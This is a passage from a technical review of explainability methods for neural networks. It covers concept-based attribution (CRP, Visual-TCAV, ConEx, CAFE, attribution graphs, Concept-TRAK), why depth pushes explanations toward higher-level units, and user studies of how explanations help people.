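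Computing the map for each concept takes one backward pass. Summing the whole map gives the concept's total credit, and summing part of it gives the concept's credit in that region. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head. CRP gave the most credit to a dotted texture, which it located on the bird's body.

Masks can also be used to trace credit from one concept to another. In VGG-16's prediction of "bee eater", one channel appeared to represent an animal on a branch. Much of its relevance came from channels in lower layers for horizontal wood, knobbly brown shapes and colourful feathers.

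The concepts here are channels that the researchers named by looking at example images. They chose the images in which a channel receives the most relevance, rather than those that activate it most. This can change how a channel is interpreted. In a network that used a watermark to recognise safes, the most activating images suggested that certain channels detected white strokes. The most relevant images showed that the network used them for written characters.

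One of these channels also helped the network recognise watermarked pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. But it responded to pumas' whiskers and spiders' webs too, so removing it could damage legitimate predictions. The network still recognised the safe with the 20 most relevant channels in the watermark's region switched off, so the watermark helped but was not decisive.

Channels with similar activations can also have opposite effects. Achtibat and colleagues found a group of channels that all responded to buttons and would have looked redundant in an activation map. For a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons received positive credit, while one for laptop keys received negative credit. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

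Strictly speaking, CRP pairs pixels with internal units. Naming a channel after its clearest examples doesn't make it a concept if it responds to both cats and cars. But in a user study by the same researchers, people detected a model's reliance on an artificial border more accurately with CRP than with the other methods tested.

### Visual-TCAV

Visual-TCAV doesn't need a channel that matches the concept. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, let the user define a concept with example pictures, as in TCAV, but calculate its location and its credit in a single image. The method has four steps:

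1. It subtracts the average activations for random pictures from those for the concept pictures, then averages over positions. This leaves one weight per channel.
2. It multiplies the image's activations by these weights, adds up the channels at each position and sets negative results to zero. After scaling to between 0 and 1, this gives the concept map M, which shows where the network recognises the concept.
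3. It calculates integrated gradients for the layer's activations against an all-zero baseline and keeps only the positive credits. It rescales them so that they sum to the rise in the class's score as a fraction of the largest rise for any class.
4. It adds up the rescaled credits, weighted by the concept map and by the channel weights pᵢ, which it has also scaled to between 0 and 1:

concept credit = Σ over positions of M · Σᵢ pᵢ · IGᵢ

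These concept scores are not additive. In the toy network, the rescaled credits are ⅔ for h1 and ⅓ for h2. If we treat these hidden units as two channels at a single position and set M to 1 for every concept, a concept with channel weights (1, 0) gets ⅔, one with weights (0, 1) gets ⅓, and one with weights (1, 1) gets 1. The three scores sum to 2, twice the credit available.

De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap, so their scores can count the same evidence twice, and that no total shows whether the user has tested every concept that matters. A score is therefore better read as the amount of evidence that overlaps with a concept than as the concept's share of the output. Scores can still be informative. For example, when a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, the score for "spotted" was more than half of the dalmatian score.

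To test the method, the researchers trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Depending on the network, between 0% and 100% of the training images carried a lettered tag that matched the class. They then put the wrong tags on test images. If accuracy fell, the network must have relied on the tags. Visual-TCAV's credits largely followed the changes in accuracy, while TCAV, which counts only signs, often gave high scores to both the tag and the object.

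The network trained entirely on tagged images had learned to classify any image without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no credit. But it couldn't credit the absence of the other two tags, because a channel at zero, like a black pixel, doesn't differ from its baseline.

### ConEx

Visual-TCAV requires users to choose the concepts and collect pictures of them. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates both tasks. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, and segmentation software outlines them in the images. ConEx keeps only attributes that are common enough within the class and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. It then builds the concept vectors from the outlined segments alone, so the background doesn't affect them.

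For each concept, ConEx multiplies a map of where the concept is present by the relevance that layer-wise relevance propagation gives to the matching channels. A position gets credit only if both are high. ConEx then zeroes the regions where the concept is strongest and measures the relative drop in the probability p of the class:

w = (p before − p after) / p before

The final heatmap adds up the concept maps, each multiplied by its w.

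Elisha and colleagues tested the maps by revealing or deleting pixels in order of credit. They also replaced the relevance scores in ConEx with those of other methods. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score are better:

| Source of relevance | Insertion, alone | Insertion, in ConEx | Deletion, alone | Deletion, in ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
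| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

With its usual relevance scores, ConEx reached 59.21 and 8.34. Every method improved when used inside ConEx, so the concept maps and weights evidently matter more than the source of relevance. However, ConEx computes the weights by deleting parts of the image and measuring the effect on the class probability. This is close to what the test measures, so part of the advantage may come from the similarity.

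A more serious concern is that ConEx's choice of concepts could hide a network's reliance on spurious cues. A language model is unlikely to list "watermark" as an attribute of a safe, and the requirement to cover the object favours concepts on the object itself. ConEx could therefore highlight the door and handle even when the network relies mostly on a watermark. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts that make sense to people may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on the explanation, but a faithful explanation has to include those correlations if the network relies on them.

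ConEx produces these heatmaps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it offers concept vectors and global explanations but no maps, because the position of an activation in a transformer may not match the position of the evidence.

### CAFE and evidence in the wrong place

This mismatch also affects the features that sparse autoencoders learn from vision transformers. People usually interpret such a feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. Attention mixes information from distant patches, so the patch where a feature is most active may have little to do with what activated it.

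Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, propose Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE), which treats a feature's activation as the output and attributes it to the input patches, usually with AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers. One feature seemed to represent despair. In one image, its activation was highest on an irrelevant patch of background, but CAFE attributed the activation to spilled pills. Another feature was hard to interpret from its most active patches. CAFE traced it to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 in a third.

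CAFE can also trace features of the class token to pixels. This token summarizes the whole image and has no position of its own, so its features can't be located by looking for the most active patch. CAFE attributed one such feature to green areas throughout the image.

The researchers tested CAFE on the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 by adding patches to a blank canvas, starting with those that received the most credit for a feature's activation. The activation generally recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first, and AttnLRP worked best of the attribution methods they tried. Features with scattered activations were rare in early layers and more common in later ones.

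CAFE explains why a feature is active but doesn't measure how much the feature contributes to the prediction. In the toy network, it would divide h1's activation of 1 into ½ for x1 and ½ for x2. Multiplying these values by 2, the weight of h1 in the output, gives the entries of the joint table. This step is needed because a feature can have a clear source in the image and still have no effect on the output.

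### Attribution graphs in language models

An attribution graph can trace credit through many layers, while a table can show only one layer of concepts between the input and the output. In language models, the graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, sparse features, and the output to be explained. An edge from one feature to a later one has a weight that measures how much the first contributes to the second.

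In the toy network's graph, the edges from h1 and h2 to the output carry 2 and 1. The edges from x1 and x2 to h1 carry 1 each, and h1's bias adds −1, which leaves an input of 1. The graph therefore shows that either pixel alone would only have cancelled the bias, which the table does not show.

Real language models are harder to trace because each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the activations non-linearly. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, describe how transcoders get around this. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds its own input, a transcoder receives the input x of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

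MLP(x) ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + b

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and b is a constant. A cross-layer transcoder lets features contribute to the outputs of later MLPs as well. Once transcoders have replaced the MLPs, the paths between features are linear, provided that the attention weights and normalisation stay at their values for the prompt. Credit can then be followed by multiplication and addition. The graph doesn't explain why the attention weights had those values.

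The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. Suppose a transcoder for the toy network has learned a feature for h1 but none for h2. The transcoder then predicts 2 instead of 3, and x3 gets no credit. Adding a node for the missing 1 would correct the total but wouldn't explain where the 1 came from. Errors in one layer can also alter the input to the next.

A replacement model can match the original network's output exactly but compute it through the wrong steps. For example, a single feature, ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2), with a weight of 3 also gives 3 for the toy image. Its Shapley values are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the same as in the original network. But its graph would show all three pixels acting together, and blacking out x3 would lower its score by 3, compared with 1 in the original. Claims based on a graph therefore need to be tested in the original model.

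Kim, Han and Kwak measured the approximation error in a related graph for the image network ResNet-50. They rebuilt each layer's activations from a dictionary of concepts and divided the size of the error by the size of the activations. Across eight layers, this ratio ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 for concepts found by clustering and from 0.48 to 1.90 for sparse autoencoders. A ratio above 1 is worse than replacing the activations with zeros. These figures do not apply to transcoders in language models, but they show why even a readable graph should come with a measure of its error.

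An attribution graph usually explains why a model gave a high score to a particular next word. Palit and colleagues point out that a model can recognise something without mentioning it. For example, after a harassment report that quotes a toxic message, the model may predict that the platform "removed" it. They therefore built graphs for the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property such as toxicity from the activations.

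They compared these with ordinary graphs for the same prompts in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They then switched off the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs, or those that appeared in both:

| Features switched off | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 0% | 41.87 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.28 | 0% | 29.84 | 25% |
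| Only in the next word's graph | 101.82 | 100% | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.50 | 38% | 2.93 | 67% |

The model seems to detect toxicity and predict the next word through largely separate features. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where most of the probe's score depends on shared features. Palit and colleagues describe the effect as consistent in a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, but switching off the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph had almost no effect in that model.

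A statistical model using 35 measures of a graph's shape could also predict which probes were more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. In layers with accurate probes, more of the credit tended to pass through a few dominant features.

### From a learned concept to training examples

Credit can also run from a concept back to the training data. In the toy example where image A set the weight on h1 and image B set the weight on h2, a table of training examples and concepts would give A 2 points through h1 and B 1 point through h2. The table explains how the network learned to use its concepts, but it doesn't explain how the network acquired those concepts, because the hidden units were fixed in advance.

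Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, investigated how a network acquires a concept. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet and used linear probes on the hidden layers to detect two concepts, snakes and a visible transition from fine detail to a smooth area. They then used TRAK, the gradient-based method for crediting training data, to measure how much each training image contributed to the probes' predictions. For snakes, the images that contributed most in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in deeper layers showed whole snakes.

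The researchers then removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images with the most credit, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Probe accuracy did not change for either concept. They conclude that a concept develops from many examples, not a few special ones.

There are other possible explanations. Removing the top-ranked images would also have made little difference if TRAK had ranked the wrong ones highest. The training set contained only about 2,200 snake pictures, so if TRAK had ranked them all at the top, every one would have been removed. The probes would then have had to detect snakes from features learned on other images, which is possible because the new probes were still trained on the original snake pictures. The test for the other concept used only 20 images, too few to reveal a small change. Konz and colleagues also note that they tried only one type of network, two concepts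 and one attribution method.

*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) traces concepts in diffusion models, which generate images by starting with noise and removing it step by step. The paper gives the example of a pencil drawing of Pikachu. An ordinary method credits the training images that influenced the whole picture, and may return other pencil drawings. But the character's owner would want to know which images the model learned to draw Pikachu from.

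Concept-TRAK gives training image i the credit

aᵢ = ∇L(concept)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(image i)

This has the same form as an ordinary influence function, with H again the Hessian, but the two losses L are different. To isolate Pikachu, the method compares the noise that the model predicts for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with its prediction for "pencil drawing". The concept loss measures how well the model follows this difference, and the other loss measures how strongly the model tends towards training image i. Image i gets high credit when both losses push the parameters in similar directions. Credit can be calculated for a concept in one generated picture (local) or for the concept in general (global).

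In a controlled test, the researchers trained a model on red and blue triangles and circles but left out every red triangle. They then generated pictures and measured what share of the ten highest-scoring training images had the same shape or colour as the generated picture. D-TRAK and DAS are earlier attribution methods for diffusion models.

| Method | Shape, familiar pictures | Colour, familiar pictures | Shape, red triangles | Colour, red triangles |
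|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

For a red triangle, DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles. They produce one ranking for the whole picture, which here reflected shape but not colour. Concept-TRAK produces separate rankings for shape and colour. In a similar test with photographs of faces, the researchers left smiling men with glasses out of the training set. Concept-TRAK scored 0.97 on that new combination and DAS scored 0.67, but DAS did slightly better on familiar combinations, with 0.96 against 0.92.

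These scores measure whether the top images contain the concept, not whether the model learned it from them, so a search for red objects could also do well. Park, Lai and colleagues therefore used another benchmark, in which a model learns a new concept from a few known images. These images are hidden among 100,000 others, and a method's score is the share of the known images that it places in its top ten. They trained only a special token for each concept, to keep the rest of the model fixed.

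In a trial with 48 samples, ordinary TRAK scored 0.04 and the full version of Concept-TRAK scored 0.955. The new losses raised the score to 0.335, and removing randomness from the noisy images raised it to 0.564. The largest single gain came from scaling the gradients at every noise level to the same length, a technique that is not specific to concepts.

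## Why deeper networks move attention to higher levels

Research on explaining image classifiers began mostly with pixels and later turned to internal units and concepts. Mutahar and Miller (2022) describe this shift in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* and link it to the layers of a network, associating pixel-level features with the lower layers and concept-level features with the higher ones. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) write in *RelP* that explanations beyond the input have become more important as models have grown more complex.

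Few papers spell out the argument behind such remarks, but it has three premises:

1. Later layers represent more abstract properties.
2. Credit sent back from the output to the pixels becomes less reliable with every layer it crosses.
3. Every added layer creates interactions between pixels that one number per pixel can't express.

If all of this is true, the case for attributing a network's output to something above the pixel level gets stronger as the network gets deeper. The link between pixels and lower layers isn't enough to make that case, because a pixel attribution divides up the final output and so depends on every layer. The argument also needs evidence that errors arise as the output is traced back through the layers to the pixels.

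### What the layers represent

One reason to expect more abstract features in the later layers of a convolutional network is that only late detectors cover enough of a photograph to respond to a whole dog. A detector in the first layer of 3 × 3 filters covers nine pixels, which is enough for an edge. Each further layer of such filters adds one pixel on every side, so a detector in layer L covers a square 2L + 1 pixels wide. Shrinking the image between layers widens the square much faster.

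De Santis and colleagues applied Visual-TCAV to the last seven layers of several image classifiers. The earlier of these layers hardly recognised "car", which agrees with the older visualisation studies they cite. Their concept maps were also finer, for example for the pews in a church. Concepts generally received more credit in later layers, but "dimples" and "spherical" sometimes contributed more to "golf ball" in earlier layers, depending on the network. In a network that sorts photographs of celebrities by gender, "lipstick" and "beard" already separated the classes in early layers, perhaps because the task is simpler.

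Credit might rise in later layers only because they are closer to the output. Linear probes avoid this problem because they test whether a layer contains a property, regardless of its effect on the prediction. Konz and colleagues trained probes on successive layers of their ResNet-18 networks. The probes for snakes could not detect them in a very early layer but became steadily more accurate with depth. The probes for a transition from fine detail to a smooth area were most accurate in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that late layers merge this pattern into higher-level concepts related to the labels. But the snake pictures came from 17 of the classes that the networks had learned to recognise. The results may therefore show that late layers keep whatever the labels require, whether or not it is abstract.

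In language models, the order in which concepts appear across layers is harder to explain by how abstract they are. Palit and colleagues looked for the layer at which a probe's score rises most sharply. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16, it was layer 14 for toxicity and layer 1 for truthfulness, although the truthfulness result in that model is weak. Truthfulness rose earlier in both models, though few people would call it less abstract than toxicity. They had introduced sentiment as an early-layer signal, but its score in Gemma also rose late. The score of their reasoning probe, which separates multi-step questions from questions about a single fact, fell below its starting level between layers 6 and 14 before it recovered.

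Later layers of image classifiers tend to represent more abstract properties, but depth is only a rough guide to where a particular concept appears.

### Neural collapse

Even in an image classifier, the last hidden layer isn't always the best place to look for concepts. Long training tends to draw its activations for all images of a class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Because the classifier is trained only to predict the label, it can lose differences that aren't needed for that, including those between the parts of an object.

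Suppose an early layer has one unit for a dog's head and one for its body. A picture that shows only the head gives the activations (1, 0), and a picture that shows only the body gives (0, 1). If both pictures give (½, ½) in the last hidden layer, a method that looks for concepts in that layer finds a single direction, "dog", and assigns it the whole score in both cases, which is correct but adds no information beyond the label.

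CRAFT avoids the problem by returning to an earlier layer to split up a concept. Collapse is rarely complete in practice, since CRAFT also finds recognisable parts in late layers. Late layers also have an advantage, because in the collage experiment their concepts were enough to produce far more of the classes than concepts from an earlier layer. The choice of layer is a compromise between detail and closeness to the decision.

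### Shattered gradients

The best-known support for the claim that credit degrades on its way back to the pixels comes from a study of how gradients change with depth. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths. Each path runs from the input to the output through one neuron per layer and contributes the product of its weights only if all its neurons are active.

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, used this to calculate how similar the gradients for two different inputs are in an untrained network. They assume that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. With L layers, a share of (½)ᴸ of the paths is then active for one input, and a share of (¼)ᴸ is active for both. The weights are random, so different paths are uncorrelated and only the shared ones make the two gradients similar.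 The correlation between the gradients is

(¼)ᴸ / (½)ᴸ = 1/2ᴸ

With 10 layers this is about 0.001, and with 24 it is less than one in ten million.

To show the effect, the researchers built untrained networks with a single input and 200 neurons per layer. They calculated the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradient had shattered and looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

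With skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the correlation falls more slowly, as (¾)ᴸ. If the network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, and multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β, the correlation falls much more slowly still, roughly as 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and of 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain network of that depth, the correlation would be indistinguishable from zero. Most large networks now have skip connections, so few people still use the plain networks that the exponential formula describes.

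The formula also has limits as an argument about attribution. It applies before training, and the researchers expect training to reduce shattering. It compares inputs that share only a quarter of the neurons in each layer, while two nearly identical photographs would presumably share many more. A shattered gradient also still gives the exact rate of change at the image, though that rate applies to a smaller and smaller neighbourhood.

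Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, suggest that shattering explains the speckled pixel maps of two trained networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet152. Their method, SmoothTaylor, averages

(xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f(z)/∂xᵢ

over many noisy copies z of the image x. The copies have to stay close enough to x for their gradients to be relevant, but far enough away to fall into different linear pieces of the network, so that the noise cancels out. This would explain why SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies, works badly with too little noise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, SmoothTaylor produced less noisy maps than integrated gradients, and its maps were better at finding the regions that mattered to the score.

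Averaging therefore repairs part of the damage while staying at the pixel level. Its success doesn't prove that shattering was the cause, since averaging reduces most kinds of noise, and both networks have shortcuts between layers that should slow shattering. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) proposes a different cause, irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. Its method, Rectified Gradient, sets the smaller values to zero at each layer of the backward pass. This makes the maps cleaner, but the method has a more serious fault than noise.

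### Convergence to rank 1

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) found that the maps produced by Rectified Gradient, guided backpropagation and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) hardly depend on a network's later layers, which decide between the classes.

Their theorem explains this for the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes back only positive contributions. Each step of the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix Z with no negative entries, so a whole backward pass multiplies it by a chain of such matrices. As the chain gets longer, the product approaches a matrix of rank 1, which has the form

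C = cγᵀ

where c and γ are vectors. For any relevance v at the output, the result is then

Cv = (γ · v) c

The vector c is the map, and the starting relevance v changes just its scale. Classes differ only in v, and software normally rescales maps before displaying them, so every class gets the same picture.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Filters that cover only one position don't mix positions, so convergence happens separately at each position. With larger, overlapping filters, convergence across the whole image is slower.

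A network with two pixels, two classes and two units in every layer shows the effect. Suppose each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below it and one third to the other:

Z = ⅓ · [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

The relevance starts as (1, 0) for class A and as (0, 1) for class B.

| Layers crossed | Map for class A | Map for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.67) |
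| 2 | (0.556, 0.444) | (0.444, 0.556) |
| 3 | (0.519, 0.481) | (0.481, 0.519) |
| 5 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) |
| 10 | (0.50001, 0.49999) | (0.49999, 0.50001) |

After n layers, the two pixels' credits differ by 1/3ⁿ. Each step averages the values from the layer above, and later averaging can't restore a difference that earlier averaging removed. The credits still add up to 1 at every depth, so a completeness check wouldn't reveal the problem.

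Negative entries are necessary to avoid convergence, but they don't guarantee it. If every unit has one positive and one negative contribution, the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives the matrix [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. After five layers, the maps are (122, −121) and (−121, 122), which are almost the same map with the signs reversed. The matrix [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]], however, is a rotation, so it keeps the two maps at right angles through any number of layers. The matrices multiplied to compute a plain gradient contain negative weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

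Sixt and colleagues measured convergence in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, using 200 images for each. They replaced the relevance at the output with two random vectors, propagated both back through the network and calculated the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. DeepLIFT and the basic form of LRP, which equals gradient times input, did not converge. All the other modified backward passes reached at least 0.99, although the αβ-rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16.

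For one photograph, the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16. In general, the converging methods produced nearly the same map for the correct class as for a random one. On a scale where 1 means identical structure, the similarity between the two maps was very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods.

One common remedy uses basic LRP for the final fully connected layers and the αβ-rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, changing the class then changes the strength of whole areas of the map, but not the details inside them. The remedy doesn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. DeepLIFT avoids the problem because negative relevance in one layer can affect positive relevance in the next. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

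These results support the argument from depth less than they first appear to, because the choice of rule matters far more than the number of layers. The theorem predicts that longer chains are worse, but the median similarity for the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 was already above 0.999999 on the six-layer network. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and LIME avoid this kind of convergence even in ResNet-50.

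Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, take a more favourable view of LRP's insensitivity. They prove limits on the size of the αβ-rule's credits that don't depend on the size of the weights. The corresponding limit for gradients is a product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. They consider this difference a form of robustness and use it to explain why LRP maps change so little when the weights are randomized. This is a real advantage when averaging maps over many altered copies of an image. But a limit on the size of the credits doesn't determine where they go. In the table above, all the credits stay between 0 and 1 while the maps for the two classes become the same.

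A map that ignores the class can still be useful if the photograph contains only one object, because it may outline that object anyway. This could be why some of these methods did well in the deletion tests described earlier. Sixt and colleagues give the single-object photographs in the standard datasets as one reason why so few people had noticed the fault.

### Whether internal units avoid the problem

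Attributing an output to an internal unit means tracing it back through fewer layers than attributing it to a pixel, so the result should be more reliable. Attribution patching offers a way to check this. It uses an activation's gradient to estimate the effect of replacing that activation, and the estimate can be compared with the true effect, which exact patching measures.

Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the network after a component was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, with almost no correlation between the two. A correction based only on the component's own curvature produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. If most of the error arises in the layers above a unit, attributions to units closer to the output should contain less of it.

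Attributing to units inside the network does not guarantee accurate estimates, however. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested attribution patching on 100 pairs of prompts in which a language model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had a correlation of only 0.006 with the true effects. When the researchers kept the same units but replaced the gradient with LRP, the correlation rose to 0.956. Their LRP rules treat the attention weights and the scale factors in normalisation as constants, so the signal passes through a nearly linear network. The rules also keep negative contributions, unlike the rule in the rank-1 theorem.

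It is still unclear which part of the network causes the errors in attribution patching. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the method was no more accurate in versions of GPT-2 Small without layer normalisation, which had been an obvious candidate. Other non-linear steps are therefore more likely to be the cause.

Distance from the output doesn't predict the errors well either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found a correlation of 0.946 between estimated and exact effects in the robot model GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 the estimates failed to capture the size of the effects. For most changes to the instructions, the π0.5 estimates were reasonable in the early layers and increasingly too small in the later ones. If errors simply built up on the way back from the output, the estimates should have been worse in the early layers.

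### Interactions and depth

Depth undoubtedly allows a network to compute more complicated functions. Take a layer with two neurons that computes

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½)

for a pixel value x between 0 and 1. The result rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding it through the same layer again gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles their number. Ten layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce a function with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons for this, because each neuron adds at most one bend. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, that the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

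The example also shows how complexity relates to shattering. The gradient is +1,024 on one piece and −1,024 on the next. Each piece is about 0.001 wide, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, so a change too small to see can reverse the gradient's sign. Integrated gradients gives the pixel f(x) − f(0), as completeness requires, but this single number cannot describe the function's 1,024 rises and falls.

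Interactions between pixels are a different matter, because they don't require depth. The toy network used throughout has one hidden layer, and its first two pixels already act only together. A single neuron can link any number of pixels:

ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + xₙ − n + 1)

The product of n black-and-white pixels is 1 if all n are white and 0 otherwise. The Sum-of-Parts bound on the errors made by crediting features one at a time depends only on the function, not on how many layers compute it. Deep networks can compute complicated interactions more efficiently, so they may well have more of them, but the objection to crediting single pixels applies to shallow networks too.

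Using higher-level units moves the interactions inside the units. In the toy network, h1 gets a clear credit of 2 because x1 and x2 interact within h1. After a classifier's last hidden layer, only a weighted sum remains, so credit to that layer's units is exact, but almost all of the network's computation is hidden inside them. Units in the middle layers still interact with each other, which is probably why COAR's linear formula for the filters of a ResNet-50 missed much of the variation in the output.

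The premise therefore justifies only units that match how the network combines its inputs. These could be groups of pixels or directions in activation space, and people need not be able to name them.

### Position mixing in transformers

Most of the evidence that deeper layers represent more abstract features comes from convolutional networks, where each detector covers a limited area of the image. After ten layers of 3 × 3 filters without downsampling, this area is only 21 pixels wide. Vision transformers do not have this limit. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches, and attention lets every patch take information from all the others in the first block.

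For this reason, De Santis and colleagues expect concept maps to be less reliable in transformers and left these networks to a later study. In the CAFE tests described earlier, scattered activations were more common in later layers, which suggests that mixing increases with depth, even though it is possible from the start.

Greater depth in a transformer can make attribution to the input more necessary, because a late feature's position is no longer enough to identify which parts of the input activated it.

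### Depth, scale and users' needs

The history of the field fits both depth and model size as explanations for the shift to higher levels. TCAV appeared in 2017, two years after 152-layer ResNets, as expected if depth caused the shift. But work on higher-level units kept growing afterwards, when models were growing much faster in size than in depth. From GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, the number of parameters rose about 65-fold, while the number of blocks rose from 12 to 32. A larger model has more parts to summarise at any depth, which is a reason to look for circuits and sparse features.

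The researchers' own reasons have more to do with people. Mutahar and Miller stress that concepts are more natural for people than pixels and easier to apply to new cases. In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes the work on CRAFT, Fel (2024) reports that heatmaps were enough to find biases in simple settings but helped real users little in complex ones. Fel considers two possible causes: the networks may reason too differently from people, or the heatmaps may show only where the evidence is, not what it is. The second cause doesn't depend on depth, since a heatmap of a shallow network doesn't show what the evidence is either.

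The shift is also partial. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still described feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users, and they treated concept methods as a complementary line of research. The argument from depth gives no reason to credit training examples, although data attribution developed over the same years.

A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in depth and compare how well attributions at each level predict the effects of changing the network or its input. Balduzzi and colleagues compared networks of equivalent size with 2 to 50 layers, but they studied gradients, not attributions. The three networks that Sixt and colleagues used differ in much more than depth.

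The evidence so far supports the premise about abstraction as a tendency in convolutional classifiers, though the last layer is often an exception. It supports the premise about degradation for certain backward rules and, in a milder form, for raw gradients, but better pixel methods can correct much of the degradation. Interactions are a good reason to credit groups of pixels or internal units, but this applies equally to a network with one hidden layer. Depth strengthens the case for higher-level units in some networks, while the demand for units that a person can name comes mainly from the people who use the explanations.

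## What studies with people show about the levels

The usual argument for concepts is that people understand them better than heatmaps, but "understanding" can mean three things. People may prefer an explanation because it seems clear or convincing. They may be able to predict what the model will do with new inputs, which researchers call forward simulation. Or they may find an error, such as a model's reliance on a watermark. An explanation can succeed at one and fail at another, so each needs its own evidence.

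### Clear explanations that did not help

Achtibat and colleagues measured how clear people found an explanation and how well they could use it to find an error. They trained two image classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around the photograph. Participants saw explanations for pictures with this border and judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. The researchers recruited 25 people for each of five methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The study had no group without explanations, but guessing would give the right answer half the time.

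| Method | Correct when the model used the border | Correct when the model ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation (CRP) | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

People who saw integrated gradients did barely better than chance, yet they reported the highest confidence, about 77%. The CRP group was almost as confident but rated its explanations the least clear of the five, even though CRP was the most useful method. The fine-grained maps from integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation got the best ratings for clarity.

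Grad-CAM users noticed the border fairly often, but when the model had ignored it, they still blamed it almost half the time. CRP reduced these false alarms but didn't eliminate them. CRP users saw heatmaps for individual channels together with example images, which gave them more information than a single heatmap, so the advantage doesn't come from concepts alone. All the participants knew which flaw to look for.

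### Predicting the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues developed the main benchmark for prediction in 2022, with 1,150 participants. People study images with the model's predictions and an explanation, then predict the model's answers for new images shown without explanations. The utility score is a group's average accuracy divided by that of a group that trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

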